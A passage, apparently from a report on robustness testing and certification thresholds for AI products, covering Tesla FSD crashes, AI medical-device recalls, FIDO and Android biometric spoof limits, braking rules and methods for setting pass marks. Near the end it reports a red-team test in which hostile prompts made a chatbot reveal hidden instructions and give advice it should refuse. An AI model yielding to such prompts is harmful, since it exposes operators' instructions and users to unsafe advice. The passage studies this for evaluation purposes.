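The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024 after a Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on struck and killed a pedestrian. The agency also had reports of three other crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. About a year and a half later, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes an investigation or moves towards a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

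In the crashes it reviewed, the US road safety regulator NHTSA found that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some of the crashes, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the warning function after a pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

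In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August and fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. One request concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA suspects that it shows what Tesla knew about the weaknesses of a camera-only system, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek. NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. The investigation was still open on 5 December, according to 试驾备忘录's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), but an AI system wrote that article from public information, so it is weak evidence.

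Tesla evidently had glare and fog on its list, because it had built a function to detect them. The useful test would have been to run that function on real drives in fog and low sun. ISO's draft of Part 3 covers how reliably such a function recognises unfamiliar conditions, but in a car the timing of the warning matters as much. A test that checks only detection would count a warning one second before a crash as a success. An evaluator would also have to measure how many seconds of warning the driver gets, and whether drivers react to a silent yellow symbol as quickly as to a red one with a sound.

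The human driver is therefore part of the system being tested. As with the sepsis alerts and the Thai clinics, the provider relied on a person to handle the network's limits, and the result depended on how and when that person learned about them.

### What recalls and crash reports leave out

Single cases don't show how common such failures are. Recall records seem to be a better guide. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. According to MedTech Dive, 60 of them, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical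 validation were more likely to be recalled.

The early recalls suggest that many of the faults were already present when the devices were sold, and that a better test could have found them then. The share of early recalls probably overstates how many, because many of the devices were new, and a device authorised in 2024 could have had only an early recall by the time of the study. The recall categories are also too broad to show which test would have helped. "Measurement error" might mean that a network failed on images from a new scanner, or that a programmer mixed up two units.

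The link between validation and recalls does not prove that clinical studies prevent recalls. Most AI devices in the US reach the market through the 510(k) route, which does not require prospective testing (American Hospital Association, *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Manufacturers who run a study anyway may be more careful in other ways too. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar link in 903 devices, but the two studies probably share most of their devices, so the second only partly confirms the first independently. They also estimated that incorrect use more than tripled the hazard of a recall, but the range of plausible values ran from no effect to a more than tenfold increase, so the role of the user remains uncertain.

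These figures lack the denominators a certifier would want. The 6% is a share of devices, not of scans or diagnoses. Recalls may also partly reflect how widely hospitals use a device, since more users are more likely to notice its faults, and a faulty device used in three clinics may never be recalled. For FSD, nobody can calculate a failure probability without knowing how far the cars drove in fog and glare with the system on. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles would be an excellent record over a billion such kilometres and a terrible one over a hundred thousand.

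The crash and recall counts are doubtful as well. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, which the regulator believes could have led to under-reporting. Nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were blacked out or were Tesla's requests to black them out, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the recall counts.

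Hospital records also miss cases, but less visibly. The study of Epic's new version counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it did not count a failure when both the doctors and the program missed a case. Alerts can prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would make the program look more accurate than it is. Because sepsis rates did not change after the switch, Wong, Currey and colleagues think this effect was small. Patel and colleagues warn that published studies may be a biased sample, since hospitals with poor results may not publish them.

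A fair comparison would require running the old and new programs silently on the same patients while doctors worked without either. The four health systems could not do this because they relied on the alerts for patient care. The IIHS could more easily make a comparison, using crashes of cars with and without the braking system. Its data did not explain why the benefit disappeared on dark roads, but researchers used them to decide which road to build at the test track.

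## Regulated products that already have pass marks

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for robustness, but some products that usually contain neural networks already have to meet one. Phones must not unlock for more than a set share of fake fingers, an eye-screening system had to reach a minimum accuracy in a trial, and new cars in the US will have to stop before hitting a dummy. Some of these pass marks are weaker than they seem.

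### Fake faces and fingers

A face or fingerprint sensor can fail in three main ways. It can reject its owner, accept a stranger who tries his or her own finger, or accept a fake made to look like the owner's. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 explains how to count the fakes that get through. For each kind of fake, the laboratory reports the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR):

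IAPAR = attempts that the sensor accepts ÷ all attempts with that kind of fake

The standard sets no limit on this rate, so certification schemes set their own. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) has some of the most detailed. The alliance is an industry group that promotes signing in without passwords, and it certifies sensors at four levels:

| | BioLevel 1 | BioLevel 1+ | BioLevel 2 | BioLevel 2+ |
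|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted, for each kind | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| Strangers accepted | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Owners rejected | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| People in the tests with fakes | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| People in the other tests | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |

A laboratory accredited by FIDO chooses 14 kinds of fake. Six are simple ones that an amateur could make in under a day, such as a printout of a photo from social media. The other eight take up to a week and some skill, such as a paper mask, a gelatine finger or a video of a blinking face. The laboratory makes one fake of each kind for each of 15 people and tries it ten times, which gives 150 attempts per kind and 2,100 in all. At the 7% limit, the sensor may accept at most 10 of the 150. It has to meet the limit for every kind, so a good result against printouts can't make up for a weakness against masks.

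Four of the harder fakes must suit the sensor's technology. They resemble the adaptive attacks that the maintainers of RobustBench say cannot be standardised. FIDO fixes the attacker's time, skill and equipment, but the laboratory chooses the attacks, with approval from FIDO's secretariat. The test excludes fakes that take experts more than a week to make, such as silicone masks. The vendor decides how strictly the sensor compares faces but must keep the same setting throughout, so that it cannot use a strict setting for fakes and a lenient one for owners.

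FIDO applies no confidence limit to the acceptance rate for fakes. Ten acceptances in 150 attempts is a rate of 6.7%, but the Clopper-Pearson upper limit at 95% confidence is about 11%. A sensor with a true acceptance rate of 10% for one kind of fake would pass on that kind about one time in nine. However, having to pass on all 14 kinds makes the test much stricter. A sensor that accepts 4% of every kind would pass only about 57% of the time, so a careful vendor would aim for around 2%. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, but ten attempts with the same mask are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

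The document gives two conflicting limits on how often a BioLevel 2 sensor may accept a stranger, 1% in its table of levels and 1 in 10,000 in its section on false acceptance. The test is only large enough to support the 1% limit. Its 25 people form 300 pairs, and even if the sensor confuses none of them, the upper bound on the false acceptance rate at FIDO's 80% confidence level is 1.61/300, or 0.5%. Supporting 0.01% takes the 245 people of the "plus" levels. At the two lower-cost levels, the vendor has to claim 1 in 10,000 from its own data, and the laboratory checks whether the test results are consistent with that claim.

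FIDO has tightened some of its limits and loosened others. A draft from January 2018 allowed an acceptance rate of up to 20% for most kinds of fake and up to 50% for the others. FIDO changed this to 7% in August 2020, when it also set the limit for rejected owners at 5%, up from 3% in an early draft. In September 2021 it introduced a lower level with a 15% limit for fakes. It also reduced the number of people in the tests with fakes from 25 to 15 and raised the number of harder fakes from six to eight. It added deepfake videos to the list of fakes in August 2023.

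The scheme tests ordinary conditions less thoroughly. Each owner makes ten attempts with changes in lighting, pose or expression, and an attempt that produces no usable image counts as a rejection. But laboratories do not have to test every environment in which the sensor rejects its owner more often, because FIDO treats these rejections as an inconvenience. Vendors can choose an extra test that limits rejections to 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups. A worst-group threshold like this would have exposed the comment filter in *WILDS*.

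FIDO has a separate programme for online identity checks, which compare a selfie with a photo on an identity document. The system may accept at most 7% of each kind of fake and less than 4% of all fakes together. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a deepfake directly into the software. Under the 2025 requirements, the vendor only has to document its protections against these attacks, and the laboratory checks the document. Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* reports that FIDO has since added injection requirements to its programme for sensors. It also cites a laboratory executive who thinks an international standard is almost two years away.

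#### Android's three classes

Google sorts the sensors on Android phones into three classes. The Android compatibility rules set the limits for Classes 2 and 3, and the figures for Class 1 come from a 2024 copy of the Android testing guide:

| | All fakes | Simple fakes | Harder fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3 (strongest) | 7% | 7% | 20% |
| Class 2 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Class 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |

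The class determines what the sensor may do. Class 3 sensors can unlock the cryptographic keys that other apps use, while Class 1 sensors can't serve other apps at all. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to aim for a better score, which they wouldn't have with a single pass mark.

Android's 7% limit is less strict than FIDO's because FIDO applies it to each kind of fake, while Android only recommends doing so. A phone that accepts one kind of gelatine finger 18% of the time could still qualify for Class 3 if it resists most other fakes, but it would fail every FIDO level.

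The two schemes also count attempts differently when the sensor can't read a fake. FIDO includes them in the total as successes for the sensor, and Android leaves them out. Suppose a laboratory makes 150 attempts, and the sensor fails to read 50 and accepts 9. The rate is 6% under FIDO's rule and 9% under Android's, so the same sensor is below 7% under one scheme and above it under the other.

In Android's test, the tester first moves the fake around the phone in steps of 10 degrees to find the position that fools it most reliably, then measures the acceptance rate there. The test requires at least ten people and at least ten attempts for each. The guide recommends a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so a phone that scores 7% may have a true acceptance rate anywhere from 2% to 12%. Independent laboratories do the testing, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs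 AI threats*.

Google introduced the 7% limit in 2018 to separate strong sensors from weak ones, according to Biometric Update's *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication*. Since then it has tightened the rules mainly for the weakest class. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* requires compliance reports for these sensors starting with Android 11 and tests with fakes starting with Android 13. The limit for the strongest class is still 7%, although critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* wanted something closer to 1%.

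#### The European specification

In April 2026, CEN ratified a specification for testing biometric products. *Personal identification* (CEN, 2026) defines the method and lists the quantities that need a limit, such as the minimum number of people and the maximum number of successful attacks. Later parts will set the limits, with a separate profile for each use of fingerprints or faces. This is one way to combine a general standard with specific ones, and disagreement over how to do that delayed the AI Act standards.

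One firm pass mark already exists under the EU's Cybersecurity Act. At the highest of its three assurance levels, a single successful attack fails the product if the attack is within the difficulty the evaluation covers. Zero successes in 150 attempts would show at 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below about 2%, so the strength of this rule depends on how many attempts a profile requires. The final draft also has a clause on products that use machine learning, with headings for systems that continue to learn and for the period between evaluations.

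### An eye-screening system with endpoints fixed in advance

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides without a doctor whether to refer the patient. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a trial described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Before the trial, the researchers set pass marks of above 85% for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it refers) and above 82.5% for specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears).

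The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after brief training. A separate reading centre determined the correct diagnoses from more detailed images taken by its own certified photographers. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

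The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The measured value is above 85%, but the true value could be a few points below 85%. This result would fail under FIDO's rule for strangers, which compares the upper confidence limit of the error rate with the pass mark. A certifier therefore has to decide in advance whether the pass mark applies to the measured value or to the confidence limit.

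In the trial, the system gave a result for 96.1% of patients, with ordinary staff in ordinary clinics. Google's system in Thailand had trouble giving results.

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a device category whose rules require clinical tests of sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals, but set no minimum. The 85% sensitivity threshold is therefore not a general rule for eye-screening software. A competitor could propose a lower one but would have to persuade the FDA that it was enough. The rules also require tests of how results vary with the operator and the camera. Manufacturers may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without a good reason. Evaluators can make the same mistake by treating noisy copies of one picture as independent.

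The FDA's general guidance takes the same approach. Its January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices asks manufacturers to plan validation in advance and report results for relevant patient groups, but doesn't set a required score. Its December 2024 guidance on planned changes lets a manufacturer get future updates to a network approved along with the product. The manufacturer must describe the updates, tests and acceptance criteria beforehand, so a pass mark can still apply after the network changes.

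### Emergency braking

The US and UN rules on automatic emergency braking test whole cars on a track. The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, dates from May 2024. It requires a car to avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The brakes must also engage at up to 90 mph when a crash with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. In the track tests above 50 mph, the test driver also brakes, but not hard enough to avoid the crash without the automatic braking.

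UN Regulation 152, which many countries outside the US apply, is more lenient. Its tests go up to 60 km/h, but a car must completely avoid a stationary vehicle only at speeds up to about 40 km/h. In the 60 km/h test, it may still hit the vehicle at up to about 35 km/h. In the version adopted in 2020, the pedestrian tests take place in daylight. The laboratory runs each test twice and may repeat it once after a failure. Up to 10% of all runs may fail.

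Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so stopping from 100 km/h takes almost three times as much distance as stopping from 60 km/h, and the sensors have to recognise the obstacle from correspondingly further away.

The number of failures a test allows also affects how easy it is to pass. A car that fails one run in ten in a given test would pass the UN's version of that test 97% of the time and a single US run 90% of the time. The US rule accepts no contact, but one successful run is weak evidence of a low failure rate. US carmakers certify their own cars, so they have to be confident that the cars would pass whenever the regulator chose to test one. In Europe, an authority approves the model before it goes on sale, usually on the basis of tests by an independent technical service.

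Many cars might not pass the US test for automatic emergency braking. The regulator, NHTSA, found in preliminary tests of 2025 models that braking systems struggle at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). On 24 November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes this sound final, but the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the change. Land Line reports that NHTSA fears carmakers could be unable to certify some vehicles and would have to stop selling them. The proposal also clarifies the permitted deviation from the test speeds and adds a check that the system warns the driver of a malfunction, according to FenderBender's *Automatic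 Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*.

NHTSA has changed little else. In November 2024 it amended the rule to correct an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian, and it rejected most of the carmakers' other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). In January 2025 it postponed the amendments' effective date in a notice with the same title (NHTSA, 2025).

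The carmakers' association sued in the same month. *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* (Boursorama) reports that the association calls the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology and the 62 mph requirement unrealistic. The association also warns that cars would brake erratically. The concern has some basis, because a system could avoid every test dummy yet also brake when nothing is there, for example at shadows. The rule therefore includes tests in which the car must not brake hard, such as driving over a steel plate, but two or three such scenes can't represent everything that might trigger false braking on a road. Safety campaigners quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) call the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

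Both sides can cite the record of a voluntary agreement. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit automatic braking to nearly all their US cars, and by the end of 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95%. But the agreement did not specify how well the braking had to work at night. A strict performance test shows how well it does, and if cars fail, the regulator has to choose between lowering the pass mark, delaying it and taking cars off the market.

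Neither regulation includes a test with reflective clothing, the condition in which two of the three cars in the IIHS study did badly. A car could pass every listed run and still hit a road worker in a safety jacket.

### Aviation

Aviation regulators limit the probability of a failure according to its consequences. For large aircraft, a system failure that could destroy the aircraft must have a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is about one in 10 million for a hazardous failure and about one in 100,000 for a major one. Engineers then work out how reliable each part of the system has to be.

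These limits apply to the aircraft's functions, not to a network's answers. A network that misreads a runway marking in one image out of a thousand might still be acceptable if another instrument catches the error or the pilot has time to respond. Test flights can't demonstrate a rate as low as one in a billion, so evidence must also come from the system's design, including its backups and monitors.

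The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly, so EASA has to turn the Act's requirements into aviation rules. The proposal would require applicants to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that it is stable and robust within them, and monitor it in use. Applicants would choose the robustness metric and the score, and would have to justify both.

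ED-324/ARP6983, which the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been drafting together, is meant to supply the engineering process for such products. It covers how a developer specifies, trains and verifies a network and documents each step. A developer who follows it will still need a pass mark from another source, because the process can't show whether, for example, 99% accuracy in fog is enough for a particular aircraft.

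### Comparing the pass marks

| Product | Measure | Pass mark | Size of the test | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in sensor, FIDO BioLevel 2 | Fakes accepted, for each kind | At most 7% | 150 attempts on 15 people | Accredited laboratory |
| Phone sensor, Android Class 3 | Fakes accepted, all kinds | At most 7% | At least 10 people, 10 attempts each | Independent laboratory |
| IDx-DR | Sensitivity and specificity | Above 85% and 82.5% | 819 patients with complete results | Trial at ten clinics, judged by a reading centre |
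| Car, US rule | Contact with a vehicle or dummy | None | Runs at set speeds, by day and night | Carmaker, with checks by the regulator |
| Car, UN rule | Speed at impact | Zero at up to about 40 km/h for a stationary car | Two runs per test, plus a repeat | Technical service |
| Large aircraft | Probability of a catastrophic failure | About one in a billion per flight hour | Mostly analysis | Applicant, reviewed by the authority |

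Nearly all these pass marks apply to a whole product in listed conditions. Each sets a minimum performance in difficult conditions, rather than a limit on the drop from ordinary conditions. None uses mean corruption error, a certified radius or accuracy under bounded pixel changes.

The rate at which a biometric sensor accepts fakes is the attack success rate of an adversarial test, with limits on the attacker's time and skill instead of on pixel changes. One minus that rate corresponds to robust accuracy. The rate also comes closest to what ISO's draft of Part 3 calls a targeted test. Certification is therefore closer to research for biometric sensors than for cars or aircraft.

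FIDO's test of strangers also comes close to testing a network alone, because the laboratory stores the images from the live tests and then runs the vendor's software on every pairing of different people, without a camera. But the product that FIDO certifies must include image capture, comparison and the final decision. A company that sells only a trained network to phone makers, hospitals or carmakers could not meet any of the pass marks in the table until somebody had built the rest of the product.

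## How to set a threshold

Most high-risk products under the AI Act have no published pass mark like those for phones or emergency braking, so the provider has to choose a threshold and defend it. ISO's draft of Part 3 requires a justification for the threshold but gives no method for choosing it. A provider can start from the harm people will tolerate, the results of the people or product the system replaces, what current technology achieves, or its own published claim.

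### From a tolerable rate of harm

Safety engineers usually start from harm. They decide how often an injury may happen and work backwards to how often a protective device may fail when somebody needs it. They call each such occasion a demand. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which each safety function has to meet a safety integrity level, a target expressed as a probability of failure on demand. The calculation behind such a target is simple:

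harm per hour = demands per hour × failure probability × share of failures that cause harm

Take an invented product, a detector that warns the drivers of vehicles in a storage yard when somebody steps into their path. All its figures are made up. Somebody steps into a vehicle's path once in ten hours of driving, or 0.1 times an hour. The driver usually sees the person even if the detector doesn't, so only 1% of misses end in an injury. Suppose that everyone concerned agrees to tolerate one injury in 100,000 hours. The failure probability may then be at most

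0.00001 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.01, or 1%.

A company with 100 vehicles that each run 2,000 hours a year would expect two injuries a year at this limit.

The 1% is an average over all conditions, and the provider has to divide it among them. Suppose that 90% of demands come in clear weather, where the detector misses 0.5% of people. These misses use up 0.45 percentage points of the 1%, leaving 0.55 for the 10% of demands that come in bad weather. The detector may then miss up to 5.5% of people in bad weather. By the zero-failure rule, the provider needs 598 independent encounters in clear weather and 53 in bad weather, all without a miss, to show each limit at 95% confidence.

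These results depend on the share of misses that cause an injury, which is the hardest input to measure. If the share is 10% instead of 1%, every limit becomes ten times stricter:

| | Injury after 1% of misses | Injury after 10% of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average limit | 1% | 0.1% |
| Limit in clear weather | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Limit in bad weather | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| Encounters needed in clear weather | 598 | 5,990 |
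| Encounters needed in bad weather | 53 | 544 |

No test of the detector alone can show which column is right, because the share depends on the drivers. The share may also change after the sale if drivers come to trust the warnings and stop looking.

Averages can also hide dangerous conditions. If fog accounts for a tenth of the bad-weather demands, a detector that misses half of the people in fog and 0.5% in other bad weather averages 5.45%, which is within the limit. A yard on a rainy coast might have half of its demands in bad weather. At the two permitted rates, its vehicles would miss 3% of people and injure three people per 100,000 hours, three times the tolerated number. The provider therefore needs a limit for each important condition, and calculations for both the average customer and the customer with the worst weather.

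Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, similarly derives a limit for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a prohibited area. A neural network looks for No Entry signs in forward camera images. Because the pilots also look for the signs, a lost or faulty alert counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows about once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier analysis of how failures combine allowed the sign detector 4 missed detections in 10,000 flights. A flight passes two signs on average, so Pai halves the limit to 2 missed detections in 10,000 signs.

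This limit applies to a sign, which the network sees in 12 images. Suppose the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. If the network missed the sign in 12% of images, independently of one another, the system would overlook fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, so a network that performs poorly on single images could meet a strict limit. But images of one sign share the same glare and fog. If misses always occurred together, the system would overlook 12% of signs. A certifier therefore can't convert a limit for the whole system into one for the network without measuring how often misses occur together.

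Aviation's guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software, as Pai explains. Engineers allocate numerical limits to functions and hardware, and they follow a stricter development process for software whose failure would do more damage. A probability limit for a neural network would therefore be new in aviation as well. This weakens Levy and Perl's use of aviation's limit of one in a billion as proof that regulators can set numerical thresholds for complex systems.

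Several guides for AI recommend starting from a tolerable rate of harm, which gives the threshold a justification that outsiders can check. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) derives minimum performance from a risk analysis and requires a test on independent random samples from a precisely defined domain. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likewise asks developers to set objectives that keep the remaining risk within a tolerable level.

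The method works badly where nobody can list the failures or count the harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* warns that machine-learning systems fail in novel and unpredictable ways, including ethical ones, and that engineers can't quantify these failures as they do those of control equipment. This is a smaller problem for the yard detector, which either warns the driver or doesn't, than for a chatbot. With a program that screens job applicants, an evaluator can count how many people lose their place on a shortlist when their CVs are reworded, but there is no agreed limit for that kind of unfairness.

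Somebody also has to choose the tolerable rate. The European draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. Its annexes on fundamental rights and on the evidence behind the criteria may help with cases like the CV screener. The German public enquiry on the draft ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If the text stays as it is, the company that sells the yard detector, rather than the people who work in the yard, will choose the limit of one injury in 100,000 hours.

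### From a person or an earlier product

If a system takes over a task that people or an older product already perform, their failure rate can be used to set the threshold. Medical researchers do this with a non-inferiority test. They choose a margin, which is the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate, and estimate the new method's failure rate minus the old one's. The new method passes only if the upper confidence limit of that difference is below the margin.

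Suppose that radiologists and a new system each miss 10% of tumours, and that the margin is 3 percentage points. If each method examines different patients, the evaluator needs about 1,240 patients with tumours in each group for the system to have an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence. With a margin of 1 point, the number rises to about 11,100. The evaluator usually needs fewer patients if both methods examine the same ones.

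Setting the threshold at the existing method's performance avoids having to decide how much harm is tolerable, because people already live with that method's results. It also works well for robustness if the evaluator tests both methods under the same changed conditions. Radiologists, for example, also make more mistakes on blurred images, so a system whose accuracy falls from 95% to 88% on those images may still outperform them. Another system may match radiologists on sharp images but do far worse than they do on blurred ones.

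Choosing what to compare the system with is harder. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) ask whether a skin-cancer detector should match the average doctor or the best one, and whether it must do so on every measure. They argue that the answer depends on the system's role. A system that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists, while lower performance may be enough for one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. They add that a system might need to outperform people to make up for other drawbacks, such as decisions that patients can't easily contest.

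Another reason to require a network to outperform doctors, rather than match them, is that its mistakes are less varied. A hundred doctors who each miss 10% of tumours miss different ones, so a second opinion often helps. If a hundred hospitals use the same network, they all miss the same kinds of tumour, and running it again on the same image gives the same answer. A network can match the doctors' average and still always fail a particular group of patients.

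An earlier product may be a poor standard for comparison. Epic's first sepsis program had an average AUC of 0.65 across 11 sites, so matching it would prove little. Small declines between versions can also add up. If each version may be 3 points worse than the last, sensitivity can fall from 90% to 81% in three steps while every version passes its test. Also comparing each version with the first one or with a fixed minimum prevents this. When the procedure is entirely new and there is nothing to compare it with, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that the provider has to judge the potential harms directly.

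### From the state of the art

The Act requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* repeats the phrase. A standards committee could apply it literally by testing the products on sale and setting the threshold at, say, the score that half of them reach. This method requires no estimate of harm and keeps the committee from demanding an impossible score, such as 95% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

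A threshold set at the best score achieved so far can still be too low. Some recent networks trained for provable robustness have a certified accuracy of about 35% at the 8/255 limit. A threshold of 35% would reflect the state of the art but protect almost nobody. On easier tasks, one company's excellent product can make such a threshold higher than safety requires. Setting the threshold at the level of the best product would also remove all its competitors from the market.

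The phrase is hard to apply even without a number. The Commission's original proposal for the Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" with regard to the state of the art. Fraser, an Australian researcher, called this criterion unworkable, especially on a narrow reading. A provider can nearly always reduce risk a little further, for example by collecting more data or adding another sensor, so the duty would never end. An older standard in safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means companies must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. That standard gives the provider a reason to stop, but someone still has to put a value on the injuries avoided. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* also looks to safety regulation to help decide which measures are "appropriate".

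### From the provider's own claim

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a formula for systems built on generative AI, which the Act's phrase "appropriate levels" leaves without a test:

threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated loss)

The threshold is the claimed level minus the tolerated loss, or the floor, whichever is higher. The claimed level is the robustness that the provider states in its technical documentation. The tolerated loss is the largest decline that the provider declares acceptable, and the floor is a minimum for the field. If a provider claims that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks and tolerates a loss of 3 points, and the floor is 90%, the threshold is 92%. If it claims only 91%, subtracting the loss gives 88%, so the threshold is the floor, 90%.

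Before each release, the program automatically compares the measured pass rate with the declared threshold and checks that the threshold is not below the floor. The second check is redundant if the provider applies the formula correctly, but it catches a provider who types in a number that is too low. The program records all three inputs with their sources, so an assessor can dispute them.

The formula works better than a limit on the performance drop for networks A and B from the section on altered data. A scores 88% on altered data and B scores 76%. Suppose the floor is 85% and the tolerated loss is 2 points. If A claims 88%, its threshold is 86% and it passes. B's threshold is the 85% floor, and it fails. The formula compares measured robustness with claimed robustness, so a provider can't gain by making its network worse on ordinary data.

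A provider can still lower its threshold by claiming less robustness or declaring a larger tolerated loss. Article 13 of the Act limits the first, because the instructions for use must state the system's level of robustness, which customers can compare with a rival's. Nothing similar limits the second, and with a tolerated loss of 30 points the threshold is the floor. The floor therefore gives the public most of its protection. Paul and Nandy take it from a published benchmark such as HELM, a broad comparison of language models, until a harmonised standard supplies one. A benchmark measures how well models perform, which may differ from how well they need to perform, so this floor has the same weakness as any threshold based on the state of the art. A floor based on tolerable harm or human performance would be better.

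Paul and Nandy tried their method on two systems, one of them a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field. Of the 200 hostile prompts they sent it, 23% made it reveal its hidden instructions and 8% got advice it was meant to refuse. They count both results as failures but do not state the threshold the chatbot missed, although their proposal aims to make thresholds visible. The rule also does not allow for sampling error. The 8% rate comes from 16 successful attacks, and its upper limit at 95% confidence is about 12%. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their inputs rest on expert judgement for now and expect court decisions and standards to improve them.

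### Wrongly passing and wrongly failing

A test on a limited number of samples can give the wrong verdict in two ways. It can pass a system whose true failure rate is above the limit, which endangers the public, or fail a system whose rate is below it, which loses the provider sales and may keep a better product from users. The usual 95% confidence level controls only the first error.

Take the test for a 1% limit from the section on sampling, 299 samples without a failure. A system with a true rate of 2% passes it about once in 400 attempts, but one with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 samples keeps the same confidence and raises that chance to 32%. Larger tests do better:

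| Test | Passes if true rate is 1% | Passes if true rate is 0.5% | Passes if true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure in 299 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| At most 1 in 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| At most 2 in 628 | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| At most 12 in 1,941 | 5% | 82% | Almost 100% |

The problem grows when a product has to pass several tests. Suppose the yard detector's true failure rates are half its limits, 0.25% in clear weather and 2.75% in bad weather. It would pass each zero-failure test about 22% of the time and both only about 5% of the time. To be likely to pass, a provider therefore needs either failure rates several times below the limits or a larger test. Generating 1,941 noisy copies of an image takes almost no effort, but staging 1,941 encounters with a dummy in fog could take months.

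Requiring a detector to pass a separate test for each kind of weather doesn't make it easier for a bad detector to pass. If its average failure rate is above 1%, it exceeds the limit in at least one kind of weather, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. Allowing retakes does make it easier. A detector with a true failure rate of 1% has a 14% chance of passing the 299-sample test at least once in three attempts, with new samples each time. A standard should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger test after a failure.

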